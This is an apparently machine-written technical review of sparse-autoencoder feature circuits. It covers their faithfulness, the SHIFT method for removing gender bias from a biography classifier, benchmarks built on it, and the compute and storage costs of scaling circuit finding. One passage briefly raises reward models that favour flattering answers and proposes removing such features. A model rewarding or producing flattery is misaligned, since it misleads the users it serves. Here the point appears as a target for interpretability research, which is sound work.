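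Both circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21. Suppose the full model's average logit difference is 3 and ablating everything reduces it to 0. The correct verb is then about 20 times as probable as the incorrect one in the full model, but less than twice as probable in a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21. The rest of the logit difference could come from many weaker features with the same roles, or from a mechanism that the diagram doesn't show. Lowering the threshold and labelling a sample of the new nodes would help distinguish these possibilities.

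Some of the 86 nodes are SAE errors, which have no texts to read. Marks and colleagues assigned them roles based on their position or the group of features they belonged to, and left the ambiguous ones outside the groups. The faithfulness and completeness tests ablate many nodes together, so they don't show that either pathway works as described. A direct test would be to ablate only the boundary detectors and check whether the model makes more mistakes when the noun inside the clause differs in number from the subject.

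### Labelling features

To label a feature, the researchers looked at the texts and tokens that activate it most strongly and at the tokens whose probabilities change most when they ablate it. For example, one feature in Pythia's layer 3 attention output is active on words about women in biographies and promotes words like "husband" and "née", so both kinds of evidence point to gender.

Marks and colleagues warn that labels may vary between annotators and with the task. In their study, machine learning researchers rated SAE features well above neurons, but Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would have disagreed more.

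The raters also tended to describe features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlook grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. This may be one reason they gave lower scores to features from the agreement circuit than to those from the circuit for classifying biographies. The ratings measure how interpretable a feature seemed to the raters, and a person can be confident about a wrong label.

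Leaving out features that nobody can label can also remove important parts of a circuit. In Gemma, some features are active mainly on the special token that opens each sequence. They can have large effects on the output, but the researchers couldn't interpret them and excluded them from annotation. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of the most connected features in a model trained on single-cell data had no biological annotation. Anyone who studied only annotated features would have missed these and found mostly familiar biology.

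### Removing gender from a classifier

The second case uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies published in 2019. Marks and colleagues made two sets from its biographies of professors and nurses. In the ambiguous set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

They built a classifier by averaging Pythia-70M's residual stream over all the tokens of a biography and training a linear layer on the result, with the language model frozen. They trained it on the ambiguous set, where gender predicts the label perfectly. They wanted a classifier that would recognise professions in the balanced set, without using that set to produce it.

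Their method is called Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT):

1. Find the features that matter to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous set, using gradient attribution with zero as the replacement value. This gave 67 features.
2. Have a person look at each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, mostly because they detect things like gendered pronouns and names. They kept features such as one for "RN" and "nurse".
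3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, retrain the linear layer on the ambiguous set with those features still switched off.

These are the accuracies on the balanced set, in per cent:

| Method | Pythia-70M: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
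| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
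| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Gender accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, as in the training data. A perfect profession classifier would have a gender accuracy of 50%, because half the people in the balanced set are male professors or female nurses. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

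Because the four groups are equal in size, the first two columns also give the accuracy for typical and atypical pairings:

$$\text{typical} = \text{profession} + \text{gender} - 50, \qquad \text{atypical} = \text{profession} - \text{gender} + 50$$

The original Pythia classifier correctly classified 99.3 per cent of male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5 per cent of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT changed these figures to 92.5 and 84.5 per cent, and retraining then raised them to 95.1 and 91.1 per cent.

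The ablation did more damage in Gemma, where accuracy on typical pairings fell from 99.6 to 77.5 per cent, so the ablated features must also have carried information about professions. Retraining the linear layer restored accuracy to 97.4 per cent. The bias did not return, even though gender still predicted every label in the training data, because the layer no longer had much information about gender to learn from. Without retraining, SHIFT did worse in Gemma than the concept bottleneck, a simpler method that describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 words chosen in advance, such as "hospital" and "tenure".

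The researchers also deliberately started with a bad Gemma classifier. Many layers did equally well on the ambiguous set, so they used the balanced set to choose the layer that generalised worst, which left the most room for improvement. The size of the improvement for Gemma is therefore not typical.

#### Attribution and judgement

Attribution reduced about 620,000 features in Pythia to 67, few enough for a person to read. It could not determine which of those features the classifier should use, because gender and profession always agree in the ambiguous set. A feature for "she" and a feature for "nurse" both help the classifier get the right label, so both can score highly. A person has to decide which to keep, based on what each feature means and what the classifier is for.

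Two rows of the table test that judgement. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing. Ablating the 55 circuit features that contribute most to gender accuracy, chosen using the balanced set's labels, gave the same profession accuracy in Pythia as ablating the researchers' choices, but a lower score for the worst group. The researchers' feature labels were therefore good enough to predict the effect of ablation, which is stronger evidence for them than a high interpretability rating. However, the researchers built the dataset themselves and knew to look for gender, so this experiment doesn't test whether SHIFT works when nobody knows the unintended signal in advance, as it is meant to.

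The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Most of these neurons were again entries of the layers' output vectors, so neurons inside the MLP layers might be easier to interpret.

SHIFT doesn't use the circuit's edges, so a ranked list of features would have been enough. SHIFT's success therefore supports the node scores and the labels, but not the claimed connections between features.

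### Was the task too easy?

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this dataset is too simple to show that SAEs are useful. Most of the benefit of ablating 55 features in Pythia came from 10 that do little more than recognise particular words. These 10 belong to the SAE on the embeddings, where each token's vector doesn't yet depend on the words around it. Ablating only these 10 gave a profession accuracy of 85.6 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3 per cent, close to the results for all 55. Ablating the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5 per cent.

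Pronouns and gendered titles can be deleted from the biographies without an SAE. The post describes doing this and then training on the ambiguous set as before. A linear layer on layer 1 of Pythia reached 93.7 per cent accuracy for profession and 89.2 per cent for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. The method even worked on another model's embeddings, so the task hardly needs a language model.

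This comparison slightly understates SHIFT. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deleting the words gave only 86.5 per cent, compared with 93.1 for SHIFT with retraining. Deleting words also requires knowing which words to delete, while SHIFT finds candidate features for a person to judge. But the main criticism holds, because a test that a word filter can pass doesn't show whether SHIFT could remove a more abstract signal. The post concludes only that the dataset is a bad test of the method.

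*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same dataset to compare SHIFT with CircuitLasso, which replaces gradient attribution with a sparse linear classifier trained on SAE features and ranks the features by their weights. A person still selects the features about gender. The paper reports that CircuitLasso needs fewer features and much less time than SHIFT, especially on large models. Filtering words also works on this dataset, so the result is better evidence about speed than about which method would find a subtler signal.

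### SHIFT as a benchmark for autoencoders

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs. The 2024 paper replaces the human judge either with a language model or with a second classifier trained to predict the unintended signal. In the second version, the test ablates the features that contribute most to predicting that signal and then computes

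$$S_{\text{SHIFT}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on the intended task. A score of 1 means that ablation closes the whole gap to a classifier trained on the intended labels. By this formula, the profession accuracies in the table give SHIFT without retraining a score of $26.6/31.1 = 0.86$ in Pythia-70M and $8.3/27.3 = 0.30$ in Gemma-2-2B.

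Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included the test in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight metrics, under the name Spurious Correlation Removal. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and focused on the results of ablating 20 features (setting them to zero). Ablation is a demanding test because it removes a concept completely only if the ablated set includes every feature that represents it. Steering a model by strengthening one or two features can succeed even when the SAE has spread the concept over many.

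In Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on this test. Their features form nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the activation without the features outside it. These SAEs were slightly worse than others on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity, so reconstruction error alone is not enough to choose SAEs for a method like SHIFT. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that simply pooling the features of several SAEs did not work well on the test. One likely reason is that each SAE has its own copies of the gender features, so ablating 20 features leaves other copies active.

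The benchmark is narrower than SHIFT. It needs only the SAE and stored activations, so it doesn't involve a circuit or the later layers of the model. A classifier for the unintended signal also needs labels for that signal, and SHIFT was designed for cases where nobody has them. A high score means an SAE separates two known concepts well, but not that a person would have noticed the unwanted one.

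### Finding behaviours automatically

Both cases began with a behaviour that the researchers had chosen. Marks and colleagues also built a pipeline that finds behaviours in ordinary text and produces a circuit for each:

1. Take passages from The Pile, a large collection of text, and keep the tokens that Pythia-70M predicts correctly and confidently. Depending on the experiment, the loss had to be below 0.1 or 0.3, which means a probability above 90 or 74 per cent.
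2. Discard cases where the same pair of tokens occurred earlier in the passage, because the model could have copied the answer.
3. Describe each remaining prediction by a vector taken from inside the model, and group similar vectors into clusters. The researchers tried activations, SAE coefficients, estimated effects, and gradients with respect to the model's weights. With weight gradients, they clustered 100,000 predictions.
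4. Find a feature circuit for each cluster, with the loss on the correct token as the metric and zero as the replacement value.

The pipeline produced thousands of circuits. One cluster contains sequences that count upwards, such as "Step 1", "Step 2", "Step 3". Its circuit has general succession features, which turn a number or letter into the next one, and narrower features that detect a repeated pattern. When "Chapter" appears again after "Chapter 3", a narrow feature copies the 3 and a succession feature turns it into a 4.

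Another cluster contains predictions of "to". Its circuit has one mechanism for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another for objects that come between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". In both clusters, the circuit separated mechanisms that the clustering had grouped together. This is useful, but it shows that a cluster can contain more than one behaviour, so a circuit averaged over a cluster may not describe any one prediction in it.

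Marks and colleagues annotated a few of these circuits and put the rest online without labels. They tested faithfulness and completeness only on the agreement tasks, and they call evaluating the clusters and circuits an important open problem. The two examples therefore show that the pipeline can find readable circuits, but not how often it does.

The first step also makes scoring harder, because it keeps only confident predictions, where the loss is nearly flat. The scores therefore depend heavily on the averaging in integrated gradients. A sensible first check would be to measure the exact effect of patching the top features in a random sample of clusters.

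### Larger models and harder targets

Work on larger models has mostly used feature circuits to explain behaviours rather than to change them. Kharlapenko and colleagues used them to study how Gemma-1 2B picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Earlier work, done without SAEs, had found that a single "task vector" inside a model can encode such a task. Kharlapenko and colleagues showed that a sum of a few SAE features, including the task-execution features in their circuit, approximates these vectors well. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* extends circuit finding to a model about three and a half times the size of Gemma-2-2B.

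For SHIFT, the more important change would be to test it on a harder problem. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* proposes applying it to classifiers that detect deception and to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model might favour answers that flatter the user, and filtering out a list of words would not remove that preference. Removing features for flattery might, if an SAE has learned them and a person can recognise them. According to the post, no known study had tried this. It suggests comparing the result with simpler methods, including word filters and linear classifiers, to see whether the SAEs are worth training.

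## How the cost grows with the network

Finding a feature circuit takes computing resources to train the SAEs or transcoders, store them, score the nodes, and score the edges. These requirements grow at different rates, so the step that takes the most computation in a small model may not be the one that makes the method impractical on a large model.

| Cost | What it grows with |
|---|---|
| Patching every node exactly | Number of nodes × one forward pass |
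| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass, for any number of nodes |
| Integrated gradients on activations | Number of points × depth × one forward and one backward pass |
| Scoring all the edges | Number of active features × one backward pass |
| Storing SAEs or per-layer transcoders | Number of them × features in each × dimension of the activation |
| Storing a cross-layer transcoder | As above, × about a quarter of the number of layers |
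| Training any of these | Number of parameters × number of training tokens |

### Scoring the nodes

The number of nodes depends on the choice of unit. In models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, Li and Subramani count between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Exactly patching 234 components takes 234 forward passes for each pair of prompts, which is practical. Patching every neuron this way is impractical, especially if each token position counts separately. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, one for each of about 2.6 million neurons at each of 1,024 positions. If a forward pass took a tenth of a second, patching them all would take more than eight years for a single pair of prompts.

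A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so attribution patching takes about as much arithmetic as four forward passes, regardless of the number of nodes.

The passes themselves take longer in a larger model. From the operation counts in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, a forward pass through one standard layer takes about

$$24\,n\,d^2 + 4\,n^2 d$$

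operations, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the dimension of the residual stream. The first term comes from multiplying by the layer's weight matrices, and the second from comparing every position with every other in attention. The two are equal when $n = 6d$, which is 3,072 tokens in Pythia-70M. For the short prompts in most circuit studies, the time therefore grows roughly in proportion to the prompt length and the model's size.

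The integrated gradients of Marks and colleagues take more compute in deeper models because each layer needs its own runs. With ten points, 26 residual-stream SAEs need 260 forward and backward passes. An 80-layer model with SAEs at three sites per layer and on the embeddings would need up to 2,410. Each pass also goes through more layers, so the total work grows with the square of the depth. EAP-IG avoids this by blending the token embeddings, so that the same few runs cover all the layers.

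Node scoring is still manageable in models of a few billion parameters. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* timed SHIFT's search for the features behind a biography classifier, excluding the time a person spends reading them. The search took 258 seconds on Pythia-70M and 908 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, a 3.5-fold increase for a model about 130 times larger.

### Scoring the edges

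The computation needed to find edges depends on how many features are active, not on how many the SAE has, because inactive features have no outgoing edges.

Suppose a model has 26 layers, an SAE after each layer, 100 active features per SAE at each token, and a prompt of 20 tokens. There are $26 \times 100 \times 20 = 52{,}000$ active nodes, and about $52{,}000^2/2 \approx 1.35$ billion pairs of them. Influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, and only to the same or later tokens. That leaves 325 pairs of layers and 210 pairs of positions, with $100 \times 100$ pairs of features for each combination, or about 683 million possible edges. If edges join only neighbouring layers, there are 25 pairs of layers and 52.5 million possible edges.

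The computation takes one backward pass per downstream feature, not one per pair of features, so the whole graph needs about 52,000 passes. Ameisen and colleagues report the same pattern for attribution graphs, where compute grows linearly with the number of active features and is mostly spent on the backward passes.

The total computation grows faster than linearly with prompt length, because a longer prompt has more active features and also makes each pass longer. Doubling the prompt from 20 to 40 tokens doubles the number of passes and roughly doubles the arithmetic in each, so the total roughly quadruples. Doubling the number of layers has the same effect if each SAE keeps 100 active features per token.

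The computation can run out of memory before it becomes too slow. A table with an entry for every pair of the 52,000 nodes takes 10.8 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and the table for a 200-token prompt would take about 1.1 terabytes. The *circuit-tracer* library's default limit of 7,500 features keeps the table to about 225 megabytes.

There are three ways to avoid computing the whole graph:

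- **Score the nodes first.** Marks and colleagues discard weak nodes before they compute any edges. With 86 nodes left, at most 86 backward passes and 3,655 pairs remain.
- **Work back from the output.** For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compute the edges into the output tokens, then the edges into the most influential features found so far, and stop at a chosen number of nodes. Until the method has explored a node, it treats the node as an error. Stopping early therefore makes the graph seem to depend more on errors than it does.
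- **Use features that cover several layers.** The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues have on the order of a hundred active features per token in the whole model, not in each layer. A 20-token prompt then has about 2,000 feature nodes and two million pairs, compared with 52,000 and 1.35 billion in the example above.

Even these smaller graphs need pruning before anyone can read them. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues keep about one node in ten and one edge in 500. They choose the nodes to retain about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

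### Storing the dictionaries

An SAE with $M$ features on an activation of dimension $d$ has an encoder and a decoder matrix with $Md$ weights each, plus a small number of biases. For Pythia-70M, each SAE has $2 \times 32{,}768 \times 512$ weights, or about 33.6 million. The 19 SAEs together have 638 million parameters, about nine times as many as Pythia-70M itself.

For Gemma-2-2B, the 26 SAEs that Li and Subramani used have about 2 billion parameters, similar to the model itself. The ratio is lower because these SAEs are narrower relative to the activation and cover only the residual stream. Matching the detail of the Pythia study would take far more:

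| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B, as studied | Gemma-2-2B, with the Pythia set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of SAEs | 19 | 26 | 79 |
| Dimension of the activation | 512 | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Features in each SAE | 32,768 | 16,384 | 147,456 |
| Parameters in all the SAEs | 638 million | 2 billion | 54 billion |

The last column assumes 64 features per dimension, with SAEs on the embeddings and at three sites in every layer. At two bytes per parameter, these SAEs would take up 107 gigabytes. An ordinary forward pass through an SAE uses every parameter at every token, so running the SAEs would take many times as much arithmetic as running the model.

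This ratio doesn't necessarily increase in larger models. A standard transformer layer has about $12d^2$ weights, and an SAE with $r$ features per dimension has $2rd^2$. Three SAEs with $r = 64$ have 32 times as many weights as the layer, whatever the value of $d$. (The overall ratio in Pythia-70M is only nine because most of the model's parameters are in its embedding and output matrices.) The SAEs grow faster than the layers only if larger models need more features per dimension.

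Cross-layer transcoders grow faster with depth, because a feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it can write to. With $L$ layers and $M$ features in each, the number of weights is

$$Md\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right)$$

where the first term counts the encoders and the second the decoders. A feature in the first layer has $L$ decoder vectors and one in the last layer has one, so the average is about $L/2$.

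With 16,384 features per layer, per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B would have 2 billion parameters and a cross-layer transcoder would have 14.2 billion. Doubling the depth to 52 layers would double the parameters in the per-layer transcoders but multiply those in the cross-layer decoders by 3.9. The decoder parameters grow with the square of the depth if the number of features per layer is fixed. If the total number of features is fixed instead, they grow in proportion to the depth.

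### Training the dictionaries

Marks and colleagues call SAE training the main bottleneck in applying their method to larger models. They treat it as outside the scope of their work because they expect other groups to release SAEs for large open models.

Each SAE was trained for 120,000 steps on batches of 16,384 activations, about 2 billion tokens in total. The compute isn't reported, but a common rule is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. For 638 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, this gives roughly $7.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations.

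Ameisen and colleagues give their own estimates for cross-layer transcoders on two Gemma 2 models:

| Dictionary | Features | Training tokens | Operations | Hours on one Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M | 620,000 | 2 billion | $7.5 \times 10^{18}$ | 4 |
| Cross-layer transcoder for the 2B model | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 210 |
| Cross-layer transcoder for the 9B model | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 3,844 |

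All three rows assume that the H100 GPU runs at half its maximum speed, which is probably optimistic for the small matrices in Pythia-70M. Farnik and colleagues took 33 minutes to train one ordinary SAE on that model. At that rate, 19 would take about ten hours.

By the same rule, training the 26 Gemma-2-2B SAEs on 2 billion tokens would take about 13 hours. A public suite takes much more time because it includes SAEs of several widths at several sites, and developers usually train each kind more than once to choose settings.

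The compute estimates for cross-layer transcoders are consistent with the parameter count. A transcoder with two million features spread over 26 layers has about 67 billion parameters, since each feature has one encoder vector and an average of 13.5 decoder vectors, each containing 2,304 numbers. This makes the transcoder more than 25 times as large as the model it describes. Training it on a billion tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, takes $4.0 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which is close to the published figure.

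The larger transcoder takes 18 times as much computation to train, although its model is only about four times as large. It has 2.5 times as many features and 3 times as many training tokens, its vectors have 1.6 times as many entries, and its features write to 1.6 times as many layers. These factors multiply to about 19. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps slightly more slowly than the number of features, so doubling the features takes nearly four times the computation. Their largest runs trained 10 million features on about 3 billion tokens for the 18-layer research model, and 30 million features on about 16 billion tokens for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

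#### Moving the data

Training a cross-layer transcoder requires the activations of every layer at once. Collecting them takes no more arithmetic than collecting one layer's, since the model computes them all anyway, but it means moving and storing far more data. For Gemma-2-2B, the inputs and outputs of the 26 MLP layers come to about 240 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, so a billion tokens take about 240 terabytes.

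Ameisen and colleagues store the activations on a distributed file system and split the features among many processors. After each batch, the processors have to add up their partial reconstructions of every layer. In a model with L layers, this takes L times as much network traffic as training transcoders separately, so faster processors alone may not speed up the training.

#### Reducing the computation

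Most of this arithmetic multiplies decoder vectors by coefficients that are zero. Software that skipped these multiplications could reduce the computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or about 13 for Gemma-2-2B. Ameisen and colleagues hadn't implemented this. Their training method for JumpReLU complicates it by also sending gradients to inactive features, though they suspect that these gradients may not be important.

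They also suggest giving each feature a single decoder vector and learning one matrix for each pair of layers. All features would share these matrices, which would convert decoder vectors from one layer to another. For the 2-million-feature transcoder, the 325 matrices would have about 1.7 billion weights, and the encoder and decoder vectors another 9.2 billion. The total is about a sixth of the original 67 billion. They didn't test whether this design would preserve the benefits of separate decoder vectors.

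Even so, they found that cross-layer transcoders did as well as per-layer ones or better for the same amount of training computation, because the cross-layer ones needed fewer features in total. A transcoder also has to be trained only once. If one took 210 hours to train and researchers used it for a thousand graphs, each graph's share of the training time would be about 13 minutes.

### Searching a hierarchy of features

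Some 2026 proposals try to reduce the cost of finding the circuit itself. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, claim to have extracted circuits from models of up to 70 billion parameters. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a sparse dictionary for each layer.
2. Score edges between features in neighbouring layers by gradient times activation.
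3. Merge strongly connected features into groups, then merge those groups into larger ones.
4. Use a neural network, trained on known circuits, to predict which large groups belong to the circuit. Open only those groups, and repeat at each finer level.
5. Test the remaining features by ablation.

They give the cost of step 2 as $O(L\,m\,s)$, so it grows no faster than the product of the number of layers $L$, the dictionary size $m$ and the prompt length $s$. But this product counts only the possible nodes, and there are also $m^2$ possible edges between two neighbouring layers at one position. Their 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers and 65,536 features per layer, which gives about 5.2 million possible nodes and 339 billion possible edges per position.

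The bound could still hold for some dictionaries, because only $k$ features are active at a time, which gives at most $k^2$ edges per position between neighbouring layers. Uddin and colleagues recommend values of $k$ between 32 and 128. A $k$ of 128 gives up to 16,384 edges, fewer than the 65,536 features in a Llama dictionary but more than the 6,144 in their dictionary for GPT-2 small. Including edges between different positions would multiply this count by about half the prompt length. A bound on edges should therefore include $k$, which theirs leaves out.

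The number of weights to train also grows with the square of the dictionary size. Uddin and colleagues call their dictionaries cross-layer transcoders, but train them to reconstruct each layer's activation from itself, as in an SAE. For each pair of adjacent layers, they also train a matrix to predict the next layer's features from the current ones. For the largest model, each matrix has $65{,}536^2$, or 4.3 billion, weights. The 79 matrices have 339 billion in total, nearly five times as many as the language model.

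The main theoretical claim for the hierarchy is that it reduces the search from $O(2^n)$ to $O(n^2 \log n)$ for a graph of $n$ nodes. The larger figure is the time needed to test every possible subgraph, which the usual methods don't do. ACDC tests each edge once, and attribution patching only needs to sort the scores, which takes $O(n \log n)$. The claimed bound is therefore no better than those of existing methods, and it leaves out the time needed for the clustering that builds the hierarchy.

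#### How reliable are the results?

The circuits reported for modular arithmetic have 49 nodes in GPT-2 small and 347 in the largest Llama model. The GPT-2 circuit kept 97 per cent of the full model's accuracy, and the Llama circuit kept 82 per cent. The results tables don't give the full models' accuracies, which matters because a circuit can keep 97 per cent of a model's accuracy without explaining anything if the model can hardly do the task.

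Several figures are hard to reconcile:

- The time for the largest model is 28,400 seconds in one table, which is 7.9 hours, and 28.4 hours in another.
- The method takes 0.3 times as long without the hierarchy, although the hierarchy is supposed to save time, and 1.4 times as long without the final tests. Both figures would make sense if the column showed speed instead of time, so the label may be wrong.
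- A comparison method described as exhaustive search took four hours on GPT-2 small and found a circuit of 47 nodes. At a thousand subgraphs per second, four hours is enough to test every subset of only 23 nodes.

The method also leaves out attention circuits, and its dictionaries fail to explain 15 to 20 per cent of the variance. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Until another team reproduces the results, they are weak evidence that feature circuits work at 70 billion parameters. Searching groups of features before individual ones may still be useful, but someone would need to compare it with simply ranking features by their gradient scores.

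### Learning the edges by regression

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* also applies CircuitLasso, the regression method that it compared with SHIFT, to the edges between features. The method records feature coefficients on many prompts and predicts each later feature as a weighted sum of earlier ones. An L1 penalty pushes most weights to zero, and the remaining ones become edges. For SAEs at sites $i$ and $j$, it minimises

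$$\|Z_j - A^\top Z_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum |A|$$

where $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ hold the coefficients on all the prompts and $A$ holds the edge weights. This takes one forward pass per prompt and no backward passes.

After the forward passes, the computation for regression depends on the width of the SAEs, not the size of the model. For SAEs with $D$ features, the matrix $A$ has $D^2$ entries, and the computation is proportional to $D^2$ times the number of prompts. In the GPT-2 small study, $D$ was 32,768, so each pair of neighbouring layers needed about 1.1 billion weights. Doubling the width of the SAEs quadruples the computation, even if the number of active features stays the same. The computation for gradient attribution depends instead on the number of active features. Regression is therefore least attractive for the very wide SAEs that large models may need.

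The paper proves that CircuitLasso takes less computation than EAP-IG under certain conditions, but the proof is for activations of the model's own dimension. In GPT-2 small, replacing 768 activation entries with 32,768 features makes the regression about 1,800 times larger, so the result doesn't apply to features.

#### Accuracy on known circuits

The speed measurements also come mostly from components. On InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits, CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds per task on an A100 GPU, EAP took 33.7 and EAP-IG took 49.1. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 wrong edges, counting both missing and extra ones, while EAP averaged 3.61 and EAP-IG 2.98. The paper describes this as the same accuracy with less computation.

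However, the known circuits are tiny. The 16 synthetic tasks have between two and eight true edges each, with an average of 3.3, so an empty graph would get an average of 3.3 edges wrong. CircuitLasso averaged 2.4 wrong edges and EAP-IG 2.2, so neither did much better than returning no edges. CircuitLasso missed an average of 1.9 true edges, more than half of them. The comparison shows that CircuitLasso is faster, but it is little evidence of whether either method would recover a large circuit.

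#### What a regression edge means

A regression weight measures how well one feature predicts another, not how much it influences it. Suppose a feature in layer 1 activates one feature in layer 2 and, by a separate route, another in layer 3. The features in layers 2 and 3 always occur together, so regression may produce an edge between them. Patching the layer 2 feature would show that the edge is spurious, because the layer 3 feature wouldn't change.

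In the paper's example circuit, which judges whether sentences are grammatical in GPT-2 small, one edge connects a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". The researchers consider this a spurious correlation, probably due to sentences that happen to contain both. They averaged each feature over all the tokens in a sentence, so an edge doesn't show which positions it connects.

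CircuitLasso could still propose candidate edges quickly, and exact patching could then check the important ones. The paper reports faithfulness similar to SHIFT's for its GPT-2 circuit, but leaves for later work the tracing of a full feature circuit in a more recent model.

### The largest models and the time to read a graph

Researchers have published SAE feature circuits, with edges and error nodes, for models with up to about 9 billion parameters. Transcoder graphs cover larger models. The *circuit-tracer* library lists transcoders for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, and Ameisen and colleagues applied their method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't disclosed. The 70-billion-parameter result of Uddin and colleagues would be the largest with a stated size, but it has the problems described above.

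Reading the graph may take longer than computing it. Suppose a person needs five minutes to look at the texts that activate a feature most and label it. The 86-node agreement circuit in Pythia-70M would then take about 7 hours, and the 223-node circuit in Gemma-2-2B almost 19. Lowering the threshold to explain more of the behaviour would add more nodes to label.

On the same assumption, reading the features for Gemma-2-9B would take much longer than finding them. SHIFT took 15 minutes to find 71 features, which would take nearly 6 hours to read. CircuitLasso found 59 features in under 2 minutes. That saved 13 minutes of computation, and having 12 fewer features to read would save an hour.

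A feature's label can be reused when the feature appears in another graph, and language models can write first drafts of the labels. Ameisen and colleagues also group features with similar roles into a single node, which makes a graph much easier to follow. They describe the grouping as somewhat subjective, and a person still has to inspect the features to decide which belong together. Edges have no labels to reuse, because each edge needs an explanation of why one feature should affect the other. A pruned graph can have tens of thousands of edges.
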